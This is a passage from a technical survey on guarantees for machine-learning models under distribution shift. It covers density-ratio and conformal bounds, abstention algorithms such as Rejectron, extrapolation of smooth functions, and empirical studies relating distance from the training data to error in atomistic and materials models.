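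Distances between photographs vary more than distances between random points. In Yousefzadeh's measurements on CIFAR-10, the largest distance between two training images was 2.8 times the average. For 50,000 independent Gaussian points with the same number of dimensions, it would be only about 1.08 times the average. Closeness can therefore be informative for photographs, but the distances are still large. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 training images are on average about 19 apart. If the nearest training image is 10 away, the error bound is below 0.1 only if L is below 0.01.

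## Guarantees that do not rest on a region around the data

Every definition so far tests each new input against a region around the training data, but some guarantees need no such region. Statisticians compare the whole distribution of deployment inputs with that of the training inputs. Learning theorists let a model abstain after it has seen a batch of deployment inputs. Numerical analysts assume enough about the true function to predict it far from any training point.

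### When deployment inputs come from the same distribution

If deployment inputs are independent draws from the distribution behind the training data, developers can bound the error rate by testing the model on n held-out examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate on new inputs ≤ error rate on held-out examples + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

If a model gets 2% of 10,000 held-out examples wrong, its error rate on new inputs is below 3.3% with 95% confidence. This bound does not depend on a Lipschitz constant or on the input dimension, so it is the same for inputs with 3 values as for inputs with 3,072.

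But the bound limits only the average error over the distribution. All the errors could occur on icy roads, and the model would give no warning when it encountered one. The bound also does not apply to inputs from a different distribution.

### Bounded density ratios

Suppose that deployment inputs have density q and training inputs have density p, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures how much more common an input is in deployment than in training. If w is at most Λ everywhere, then

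error rate in deployment = ∫ w(x) p(x) dx ≤ Λ · (error rate in training)

where the integral runs over the inputs that the model gets wrong. With a 0.1% error rate on the training distribution and Λ = 10, the deployment error rate is at most 1%. If the ratio exceeds Λ on some inputs, the bound still holds after adding the probability of meeting one of them in deployment.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the ratio to bound the error on a new input x. Ordinary conformal prediction treats all held-out errors equally, whereas this version gives each of them a share of the total weight:

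share of example i = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

The new input's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, counts as an infinite error. The bound is the smallest number for which the held-out errors at or below it have a combined share of at least 1 − α. The new error exceeds the bound with probability at most α, however poor the model is. If the new input's share is greater than α, the bound is infinite. With 999 held-out examples of weight 1 and α = 0.01, this happens when w(x) is above about 10, so the method in effect abstains on inputs that are much more common in deployment than in training.

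The method needs the ratio, at least up to a constant factor. Developers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, which requires a sample of deployment inputs but no labels for them. The probability guarantee holds exactly only if the ratio is exact.

### Why the ratio explodes in high dimensions

Small differences in many coordinates multiply. Suppose every pixel of a black-and-white training image is white with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and in deployment the probability is 0.6. Each white pixel contributes a factor of 1.2 to the ratio, and each black pixel a factor of 0.8. The table shows the largest possible ratio, the ratio for a typical deployment image, and roughly how many equally weighted examples are equivalent to 50,000 weighted ones.

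| Number of pixels | Largest ratio | Typical ratio in deployment | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 34,000 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁷ | 7.5 | 990 |
| 3,072 | 10²⁴³ | 10²⁷ | fewer than 1 |

In 3,072 dimensions, even the typical ratio is far too large for a useful bound, although the images have only become slightly brighter.

In *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind for comparisons between treated and untreated people, which also require a bounded ratio between two distributions. If the bound stays fixed as researchers record more variables about each person, the difference between the groups, averaged over the variables, has to shrink towards zero.

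The reason is simplest for independent variables. If the ratio never exceeds Λ, the average of its logarithm is at most ln Λ. That average is the sum of one non-negative term for each variable, so the terms can add up to no more than ln Λ, however many variables there are. With 100 pixels and Λ = 10, if the probability of white rose equally in every pixel, it could rise only from 50% to 51.2%. The restriction is milder if only a few variables change, or if the variables are so strongly correlated that they carry little separate information.

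### A camera in a new environment

Engineers can avoid the problem by comparing the distributions of a quantity with far fewer dimensions than the input. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that steer by camera. A perception network estimates the system's state from an image, and a known controller acts on the estimate. The method compares how the estimates vary at each true state, so it doesn't need to model the distribution of images.

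The researchers divide the possible states into small tiles. For each tile, they collect estimates in a training environment E and compute confidence intervals for the probability of each possible estimate. The intervals define a whole family of models of the system. A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event in such a model, then finds the lowest probability of a safe run in the family, 1 − β. Their first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α over the training data,

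P(a run in environment E is safe) ≥ 1 − β

To check whether the old family still fits a new environment E′, they collect fresh data there. They start from a uniform prior over the probabilities of the estimates in each tile, update it with the new data and draw samples from the posterior. The share of samples that fall within the old intervals is the confidence that the tile still fits. By the second theorem, if the family contains the new system with confidence 1 − γ, then with that confidence a run in E′ is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

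One test used a simulated agent that had to reach a waypoint from noisy estimates of its position. From the starting corner, the verified probability of success was at least 0.69. On four new data sets from the unchanged environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a large constant error in the position estimates, the confidence was zero, and the agent's actual success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the family, so the test provides little evidence about borderline cases.

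The confidence figures also do not meet the theorem's condition, because they are medians over the tiles and the theorem requires every tile to fit. The minimum over tiles, which Peper and colleagues describe as a conservative alternative, can still be too high. If 576 tiles each fit with probability 0.999, independently, the probability that all of them fit is only 0.56.

The approach handles dependent inputs well because its unit is a complete run instead of a single image. But developers need images labelled with true states from the new environment where they want the guarantee. The number of tiles also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and both of the paper's test systems have two.

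### Learning when to abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any deployment distribution Q, even one that does not overlap with the training distribution P, but assumes that the true function f belongs to a known class C of functions with two possible outputs. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs it will classify.

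The error rate is the probability, under the deployment distribution Q, that an input is in S and h gets it wrong. The rejection rate is the probability, under the training distribution P, that an input is outside S. No general limit on rejections under Q is possible, because the right response to a completely unfamiliar Q may be to reject everything. However, the probability that a deployment input is rejected and has a density ratio Q/P of at most Λ is at most Λ times the rejection rate under P. In this setting, a large density ratio can therefore make the model reject more inputs, but it does not weaken the bound on errors.

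The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Find a function h in C that fits the training labels.
2. Look for another function c in C that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many accepted deployment inputs as possible.
3. If the disagreement covers more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, reject every input on which c and h differ, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

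Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The true function f is in C and agrees with h on the training inputs. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted deployment inputs, f would be a valid choice for c, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training input, so it rarely rejects new draws from P.

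The bound depends on the VC dimension v of the class, which is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate under Q is at most 2ε and the rejection rate under P at most ε, where

ε = √(8v ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

A halfspace classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, has v = d + 1 in d dimensions. For inputs with 3,072 values, an error bound of 1% requires about 24 billion labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. The number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, whereas the number of points needed to cover a region with balls grows exponentially. Neural networks need far more examples for the same bound, over 100 trillion for a ResNet-18 if v is about the number of weights (11 million).

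Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some classes, where no learner can push errors and rejections below the order of √(v/n). Ordinary learning without a shift achieves about v/n. If no function in C is perfect and the best one errs at a rate η on both distributions, no method can in general guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is about 10% when η is 1%.

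In a small experiment, a classifier trained on lower-case handwritten letters was tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of the algorithm that chooses which inputs to accept without using training labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

### Why the deployment inputs have to come first

Suppose the true function is 1 on some unknown interval of the line and 0 elsewhere, and every training label is 0. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. Answering 0 everywhere would be wrong on every deployment input if those inputs all fell in the interval. Rejecting every input that falls in a gap would be safe, but it would reject almost every new input, including ordinary ones.

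A learner that has seen the deployment inputs can do better. It rejects inputs only in gaps that contain more than k of them and answers 0 everywhere else. The hidden interval fits into a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. The learner may therefore answer an input that arrives alone but reject the same input when it arrives with a thousand similar ones. Fixed membership tests cannot make that distinction, nor can OOD detectors that judge each input by its features.

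A guarantee that requires data in advance suits tasks whose inputs arrive in batches, such as a day's worth of medical scans. A robot that has to act immediately can use recordings from earlier operation, but then the guarantee covers only future inputs from the same distribution as those recordings. If conditions change again, the robot needs a new batch of recordings.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole deployment sample

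Step 2 of Rejectron can be very slow, because finding the function in C with the fewest errors is computationally hard even for simple classes. To obtain faster algorithms, *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner reject a deployment sample as a whole. With high probability, if the learner accepts, its error rate on the deployment distribution must be at most ε. It must also accept with high probability if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. It may reject any other sample, even if the shift is harmless.

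These guarantees assume that the training distribution is simple, such as a Gaussian, but assume nothing about the deployment distribution. The general method computes the average of every product of up to k coordinates in the deployment sample, and rejects the sample if any average differs noticeably from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier.

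This works when two polynomials of degree k enclose the true function, one from below and one from above, and the average squared gap between them is small on the training distribution. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so if the two distributions' averages agree up to a high enough degree, the gap is small on the deployment distribution too. For k = 4, the number of averages grows from about 4.6 million in 100 dimensions to about 3.7 trillion in 3,072.

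More recent work has improved the running times and shown where they cannot be improved. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, return to rejecting single inputs. Among inputs that the classifier gives the same label, their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average is much larger over the deployment inputs than over the training inputs. It then rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest and repeats the search. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the latest bounds for rejecting whole samples. The table shows some of the results, omitting constant factors in the exponents.

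| True function | Training inputs | What the learner can reject | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace through the origin | log-concave | whole sample | polynomial in d/ε |
| Any halfspace, exact fit | Gaussian | whole sample | at most d^(log(1/ε)) |
| Any halfspace, imperfect fit | Gaussian | whole sample | between d^(1/ε) and about d^(1/ε²) |
| Function of a fixed number of halfspaces | log-concave | single inputs | polynomial in d for a fixed error rate |
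| Convex set | Gaussian | whole sample | at least 2^d |

The lower limit of d^(1/ε) applies to algorithms that use the data only through averages, including gradient descent. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the two limits in that row are 10²⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ steps. The formulas describe growth and do not estimate the number of steps for particular values, but they show that learning even a flat boundary can take very many steps when the fit is imperfect.

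The simple training distribution is also essential. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without assumptions on the training distribution, rejecting whole samples is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. An efficient algorithm even for halfspaces would therefore imply one for a long-standing problem in learning theory that researchers widely believe to be intractable. The proof converts a learner that rejects whole samples into one that rejects single inputs. Each rejected sample gives a little information about how deployment inputs differ from training inputs. The conversion combines many such rejections to split the input space into parts, then rejects the parts where deployment inputs are far more common than training inputs, which is a density-ratio test on a coarse scale.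 The paper also shows that a learner can learn halfspaces efficiently from any training distribution if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before deployment.

### When the correct answers change

Unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a change in the correct answers. If the roads freeze and no sensor measures ice, a car sees the same speeds as before but needs a longer distance to brake. Researchers represent this possibility with λ, the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single function in C achieves. A standard bound, which Stavropoulos takes as a starting point, is

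deployment error ≤ training error + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy is the largest amount, over all functions f in the class, by which the classifier h disagrees with f more often on deployment inputs than on training inputs. A sample of each kind of input can be enough to estimate it without the density ratio, although the computation can take exponential time. But λ depends on the deployment labels, so developers generally cannot estimate λ without them.

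Stavropoulos removes the training error from the bound by training h so that its rate of disagreement with each f on deployment inputs is at most f's training error plus ε. Let f* be the function that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong, either f* is wrong or h disagrees with f*, so the deployment error of h is at most λ + ε. This improves the bound, but it still depends on the unknown λ.

When the learner rejects single inputs, λ can do more damage. Let λ_train and λ_deploy be the two error rates of f*. If the learner may reject at most a fraction η of inputs from the training distribution, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' guarantee is

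error on accepted inputs ≤ λ_deploy + (λ_train + lowest training error in C) / η + ε

If all three error rates are 0.1% and η is 5%, the bound is 4.1% plus ε. Lowering η to 1% raises the bound to 20.1% plus ε. A learner that rarely abstains therefore has a small bound only if its class fits the truth almost perfectly.

### Assuming more about the true function

Another group of bounds uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into another. If the model's error has Lipschitz constant L, then

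average error in deployment ≤ average error in training + L · (Wasserstein distance)

The Lipschitz bound for balls extends to whole distributions when the shift between them is measured in Wasserstein distance. Gahlawat and colleagues limit this shift by design, with a low-level controller that keeps the distribution of a robot's states within a known Wasserstein distance of the intended one.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, point out that such bounds become very weak in high dimensions. Suppose the training inputs fill the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and the deployment inputs fill the cube [0, 1 + δ]ᵈ. Stretching the first into the second moves a point x by δ‖x‖. The squares of the coordinates average 1/3, so ‖x‖ is about √(d/3), and the Wasserstein distance grows like δ√d. For d = 3,072 and δ = 0.1, it is about 3.2. With L = 1, the bound allows an average error of 3.2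 however much training data there is.

They obtain much stronger results for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that they extend to complex numbers and have a derivative there. The values of such a function on a small interval determine its values wherever it extends, so extrapolation is possible in principle. The difficulty is stability. Consider a polynomial of degree n that fits data between −1 and 1. At a point ω > 1, it can magnify a small error by roughly ζ(ω)ⁿ, where

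ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1)

At ω = 1.25, ζ is 2, so a polynomial of degree 10 can magnify an error about a thousandfold.

The class they study limits how close the function's singularities, the points where it breaks down, can come to the training data. For each coordinate i, take an ellipse in the complex plane that surrounds the interval from −1 to 1 and extends a distance tᵢ beyond each end of it. The function has to be holomorphic on every combination of ellipses that satisfies

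b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … ≤ B

and its absolute value there can be at most 1. B is a budget, and bᵢ is the price of extending coordinate i. A high price means that the function may break down just outside the training interval in that coordinate. The prices have to fall quickly enough for their sum to be finite, so the function becomes smoother in later coordinates. Under this condition, even infinitely many coordinates do not make the number of examples explode.

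### How far the guarantee reaches

The main theorem assumes m training inputs drawn uniformly from the cube between −1 and 1 in every coordinate. The deployment inputs can have any distribution on a larger box, from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ in coordinate i. Let p be a number between 0 and 1, where a smaller p means a faster fall in the error. The main condition is

Σᵢ bᵢ (ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1) − 1) < B

together with a requirement that the terms bᵢ ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1) fall quickly enough. Then, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

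largest error in the larger box ≤ C · (m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p) + ‖e‖ / log² m

Here e is the list of errors in the training labels, and C depends on the prices, the budget, the box and p. The bound covers every input in the larger box, so the guarantee is still support-restricted. But the smoothness of the true function determines the size of that box, and most of the box can be far from any training input.

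One of the test functions shows how far the theorem reaches. It is a product of 32 factors, where factor i is proportional to

1 / (xᵢ + 1 + 2i²)

The first factor breaks down at x₁ = −3, and the others break down much farther out. If the larger box has equal sides, the theorem guarantees that the error eventually vanishes for any ω below 1.343, but the error falls extremely slowly near that limit. ω has to be below about 1.08 for the error to fall like 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. Even a box of that size has more than 12 times the volume of the training cube in 32 dimensions, so over 90% of inputs drawn uniformly from it lie outside the cube.

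The sides can also grow without limit if later coordinates matter less and less. If the coordinate weights fall like 1/i³ from a low enough starting value and the sides grow like √i, a deployment input can be ten times as far from the centre in coordinate 100 as any training input. The error still falls almost as fast as m^(−0.75), compared with about m^(−2) inside the training cube.

The logarithms make the bound weak for realistic sample sizes. With natural logarithms, a million examples count as only about 27 in the first term. In the noise term, if every label is off by 0.01, ‖e‖ is 0.01√m, which grows faster than log² m, so beyond a certain sample size, more data of the same quality make the bound worse.

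In experiments, extrapolation worked better than the theory predicts. For the 32-factor function, a polynomial method still improved with more data at ω = 1.6 and 1.8, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Adcock and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks on standard engineering formulas. For a circuit with six inputs, the error fell like m^(−0.4) inside the training cube and like m^(−0.19) on a cube with sides 30% longer. For a piston with seven inputs, the exponent was −0.44 inside the training cube and −0.21 on a cube with sides 40% longer. Networks trained to solve fluid-flow equations also improved with more data when the test inputs were much rougher than any in training, though sometimes slowly.

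The theorems' guarantees do not cover the networks in the experiments, because the experiments used different methods. The polynomial method in the theorems is generally impractical to compute, and the neural network version uses a specially constructed architecture whose hidden weights can take only certain values. Both methods also depend on the size of the larger box, which the methods in the experiments did not use.

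### What a user has to know about the target

Training does not require knowing bᵢ or B, but computing a numerical guarantee does. A user has to know how far the true function extends in each coordinate without a singularity, how large it can become there, how large the label errors are, and which box will contain the deployment inputs. The user also needs a value for C, since a rate of improvement alone does not bound the error for any particular sample. Checking that an input lies in the box is then trivial.

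The training data cannot provide this information about the function. For example, adding 0.001/(x + 1.1) to a function changes its values between −1 and 1 by at most 0.01, which could easily be mistaken for noise. But the added term is infinite at x = −1.1, just outside the training interval.

The knowledge has to come from elsewhere, usually from the equations that govern the system. Mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many differential equations, including several for heat and diffusion, depend holomorphically on the equations' parameters. A model that replaces a slow simulation of such an equation is therefore a good candidate for this kind of guarantee. A robot's dynamics are a poor candidate if its gripper can touch an object, because the forces change abruptly on contact. Image classification does not fit the theorem either, because labels jump from one class to another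 and photographs are not distributed uniformly over a cube.

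## Whether being inside predicts a small error

Definitions of the training support differ in what being inside implies about the model's error. Defining it as balls around training points gives an error bound inside them if the Lipschitz constant is valid. For the other definitions, experiments are needed to show whether the error inside is small, and most experiments measure only the average error.

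### Average accuracy and the error at a point

Let E be the set of inputs on which the model's error exceeds ε, and suppose that E has a probability of 1%. For any region R, the part of E inside R satisfies

μ(R ∩ E) ≥ μ(R) + μ(E) − 1

because two sets whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap. If R holds 99.5% of the probability, at least half of the errors lie inside it, however cleverly the engineers drew it. A guarantee with bound ε therefore cannot cover more than 99% of inputs, and it can reach 99% only if R leaves out almost exactly the inputs on which the model errs.

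A test only loosely related to the error does much worse. Suppose it rejects the 10% of inputs farthest from the training data, and these include 30% of the errors. The error rate among accepted inputs falls from 1% to 0.78%, but the guarantee is still false.

An average can also hide how well a model does on most inputs. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) tested models on 5,000 arrangements of atoms, a few of which had atoms closer together than any in the training data. It excluded these using only the smallest distance between atoms, not the error. This removed 13 to 16 arrangements, any one of which could dominate the root mean square error. For example, if 4,999 errors are 1 and the last is 1,000, the root mean square error is about 14. Excluding inputs outside a simple region can thus remove gross failures, but this does not show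 that the remaining errors are all small.

### Density and the forces between atoms

Much of the evidence comes from interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. They replace a slow quantum-mechanical calculation called density functional theory (DFT). Researchers can run DFT on almost any arrangement of atoms, so they can measure a model's error both near the training data and far from it.

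In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) used three collections of atomic structures. The first had 1,000 arrangements of liquid water (192,000 atoms in total) for training and 54 forms of ice for testing. The second covered six chemical elements, with a random tenth of the structures held back. The third had 1,000 arrangements of a flat cluster of 13 gold atoms at each of five temperatures.

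The researchers described each atom's surroundings by a long list of numbers and kept only the main directions in which these lists vary. Every test point lay in the convex hull of the training points when they kept two directions, but almost none did when they kept 10 to 20. Some test points for copper, nickel, silicon and germanium stayed inside, but these were nearly all exact copies of training points. The models needed the additional directions to reach their best accuracy, so they made their accurate predictions outside the hull.

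For the six elements and the gold cluster, Zeni and colleagues also estimated the density of the training data at each test point. They counted the training points in a ball, as in the simple estimate used for level sets, but chose the number of neighbours separately for each point and computed the ball's volume in the data's intrinsic dimension. When they grouped test points by density, the average force error was higher where the training data were sparser.

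The relation was much looser for individual atoms. Among points of similar density, the standard deviation of the error was about half its average. The distance to the nearest training point and the disagreement among five models trained on different parts of the data each predicted the error about as well as the density did. A standard density estimate that ignored the intrinsic dimension predicted it less well. These results favour density over the hull as a guide to typical error, but they don't establish an upper limit on the error at any density.

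### New materials that the training data already cover

A test can look like extrapolation and still use inputs close to the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests of models trained without a whole group of materials, such as all those containing magnesium, and then tested on that group. The tests used three databases with about 76,000, 146,000 and a million entries. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements.

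The researchers measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average of the correct values. In the middle-sized database, a graph neural network had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the withheld elements, compared with 68% for a much simpler method based on decision trees.

To explain these results, they mapped the models' representations of the materials to a plane and estimated the density of the training data there. In a test on materials with five or more elements, 92% of the test materials lay in well-covered areas, although every training material had four elements or fewer. When they withheld the oxygen compounds in another database from training, only 13% of them lay in such areas. R² was above 0.9 for some of the compounds inside these areas and close to 0 for those outside.

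Density in the plane therefore separated easy tests from hard ones much better than the chemical labels did. But some materials in dense areas still had large errors. A two-dimensional map can also place distant points close together, as Balestriero and colleagues showed with their pictures of cube corners.

More training data did not always help either. With hydrogen compounds withheld from the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the average error on those compounds about five times as large. Adding training points never shrinks their convex hull or a union of fixed-radius balls around them, so either region can grow while the error on some inputs rises.

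Further training can have a similar effect. In *Foundation interatomic potentials capture structural disorder in metallic glasses*, Massa, Leoni and colleagues (2026) took a model already trained on a broad database, which included hot and disordered materials, and trained it further on small repeating cells of atoms. Its force error on a metallic glass rose from about 80 to about 110 meV/Å. A description of the data alone cannot show such a change in the model.

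### How closely position tracks error

Several studies from 2026 report the Spearman correlation between an input's distance from the training data and the model's error. This correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if inputs farther from the data always have larger errors, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

Du, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials*, compared nine models on 7,599 structures, using the distance from each atom's surroundings to the nearest training example with the same central element. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) instead uses a score from the model's internal features. *A budget-dependent crossover between coverage- and response-based training-set selection* (2026) also uses internal features to measure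 how novel an input is.

| Measure of position | Test data | Correlation with force error |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training example | 7,599 structures with many elements | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Score from internal features | held-out data from a training database | 0.497 |
| Score from internal features | a more varied collection | 0.617 |
| Novelty in internal features | small molecules | 0.86 |
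| Novelty in internal features | amorphous carbon | 0.89 |
| Novelty in internal features | carbon with defects | 0.91 |

The figures are not directly comparable, because a more varied test set tends to produce a higher correlation. However, the association is in the same direction in all of them, and it can be strong.

Even a strong rank correlation between distance from the data and error may leave some large errors inside the training support. Suppose that distance and error follow a joint Gaussian distribution after a suitable change of scale, and that a membership test accepts the 90% of inputs closest to the data. With a rank correlation of 0.5, about 45% of the worst 1% of errors fall inside the accepted region. With a correlation of 0.9, only about 1% of them do, but that is still around 80 inputs in every million.

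Du and colleagues' results also show that knowing an input is close to the training data may help to predict the error in one output of a model and be almost useless for another. In the quarter of structures farthest from the training data, the median force error was 1.59 to 2.49 times as large as in the nearest quarter, depending on the model. For energy, the rank correlation between distance and error was only between −0.12 and 0.11.

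The error also depends on the direction of a deviation. For the same pair of elements and the same change in distance, the force error was 1.81 to 1.95 times as large when atoms were closer together than usual as when they were farther apart. Forces change more steeply when atoms are close. A ball of fixed radius does not distinguish between the two directions, although a Lipschitz constant large enough for the steeper changes at short distances would still give a valid bound.

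In one comparison, the structures with larger errors even looked more typical of the training data. Du and colleagues measured how uneven the distances from an atom to its neighbours are. The distribution of this quantity in the largest training database overlapped by 0.57 with that of the benchmark structures with the lowest errors, and by 0.84 with that of the structures with the highest errors. The database contained many uneven arrangements, but the models still predicted them poorly. This is only one property, so the structures may have been atypical in other respects.

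The researchers predicted errors better when they trained a separate model on measured errors. This model used a structure's elements and geometry to predict its average force error. On structures not used to train it, its predictions were off by about 29 meV/Å on average, compared with 72 meV/Å for a constant guess. A region based on such predictions could exclude difficult inputs near the training data, but it would also need a bound on the second model's error.

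The association can be weak outside materials science. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026), the tenth of predictions with the largest errors, 1,185 samples, accounted for 39.7% of the total error. The tenth farthest from their nearest training sample accounted for only 16%. Rejecting that tenth would lower the average error by about 7%.

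Limiting predictions to a region can still make average accuracy easier to estimate. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) compares estimated and true accuracy for environmental maps. The estimates were too optimistic when the maps included conditions unlike the training data, and limiting the maps to an "area of applicability" brought the estimates closer to the true accuracy. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) also reports larger errors where training data is sparse, but some of its tests judge groups of inputs, so a group can pass even if one prediction in it is badly wrong.

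### Straight lines far from the data

What a network computes outside the data depends on its architecture and training. A ReLU network uses units like those in the six-neuron example, which output zero up to a threshold and rise in a straight line after it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, study such a network g along a ray from the origin in direction v. They prove that, far enough out, each further step h changes the output by an amount proportional to h:

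g((t + h)v) − g(tv) → β · h as t grows

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data, and the gap between the actual slope and β shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. The proof covers extremely wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps. In experiments with networks of other widths and depths, the outputs also became almost linear just outside the training range.

Extrapolating in a straight line gives the wrong values for most curved functions. If a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its braking distance is 17 metres from 60 km/h and 69 metres from 120 km/h. A network that learned the curve up to 60 km/h and extended it in a straight line, using the slope at that speed, would predict only 52 metres at 120 km/h.

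The continuation is right if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction. Xu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the same kind of wide network approaches the true function everywhere as the sample grows. Their experiments show much larger errors when one input never varies in training, as would happen if an ice sensor had recorded only dry roads.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) extends the explanation to functions made of several straight pieces. A ReLU network can extrapolate |x| correctly if the training interval includes the corner at zero, but it cannot extrapolate a zigzag whose later corners lie outside the training interval, even if it has enough units to represent them all.

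They also point out that such a network has errors inside the data whenever the true function curves. If f has a constant second derivative f″, the largest error of the best straight-line approximation over an interval of width h is |f″|h²/16. For x² and an interval of width 1, this is 0.125. The networks they trained had largest errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times this minimum. The error inside the training interval is therefore not zero, though dense training data can make it small.

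### A drift towards a constant answer

Networks with many inputs often behave differently, and their outputs tend to approach a single constant as the inputs become less like the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in image and text models tested on eight datasets. The constant was close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data.

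Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. They propose that unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with the weights, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. In the networks they examined, the output from the biases alone was close to the best constant answer.

A constant answer has a small error if the correct answers vary little. It can also be useful when it is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction gives abstaining the highest reward. As the images became noisier, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, which could not abstain, continued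 to name a class.

Outputs usually drift toward the constant, but not always. A classifier's outputs moved away from the constant on images of digits altered to mislead it. A model that estimates age from faces predicted higher ages as specks of noise were added to the images, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

Rocha and colleagues attribute the two patterns to different types of network. Straight-line growth is typical in networks with few inputs, no limit on the output and no normalisation (rescaling of internal activations). Drift towards a constant is typical in networks that have many inputs and limit their outputs or activations. Rocha and colleagues consider this drift more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middle value attracts less suspicion than an implausibly large one.

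Knowing the true function can make some distant inputs easy to predict, as with the smooth functions that Adcock and colleagues study. Rocha and colleagues trained models of sin(x² + y²), which repeats as the distance from the origin grows, on 1,200 points in a band around the origin and tested them farther out. The repetition and the training data together determined the answer for 56.3% of the distant inputs, and a search over formulas recovered the function almost exactly. The inputs with determined answers were on average farther from the training data than those with undetermined answers, so ranking by distance would put the two groups in the wrong order.

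However, an ensemble of neural networks failed about equally on both groups, with average errors of 4.43 and 4.21. A distance test that rejected all of these inputs would have been too strict for the formula but right for the networks, so a region that suits one model can be wrong for another trained on the same data.

### Measuring the largest error in a fixed region

Testing whether being inside predicts a small error requires an experiment that fixes several regions in advance and compares the largest error in each. *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (2023) comes close to this for one definition of "inside". It used 80% of each dataset to draw a convex hull in five dimensions around as many accurate predictions as possible, and held back the other 20% to check the hull. It compared the distributions of errors inside and outside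 the hull, which is more informative than comparing averages but does not establish the largest possible error inside. *FP-DeErr* (2026) counts the atoms with large force errors, which would also be a useful measure for such an experiment.

Researchers would need a task where they can calculate the correct answer for any input, such as one involving DFT forces or a simulated robot. They would build a hull, a density region, a feature-space region and a union of balls from the same training sample. The regions would need equal coverage, say 95% of held-out inputs, because a smaller region can have a lower maximum error just by excluding more inputs. If the hull covered less than 95%, the researchers would have to add a margin or report that it failed the requirement.

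After fixing the regions, the researchers would measure the largest error found in each, using both new random inputs and a search that moves towards larger errors. The search is necessary because random inputs alone can miss a small area where errors are large, as they can when used to estimate a Lipschitz constant. The researchers would have to give each search the same amount of computation and repeat the comparison with different models trained on the same data.

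A single error above the stated bound would refute the guarantee for that region. If one definition repeatedly gave a much lower maximum error than the others at the same coverage, engineers would have good reason to prefer it, but they would still need a proof to rule out errors that the search missed.

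## When the system or an adversary chooses the inputs

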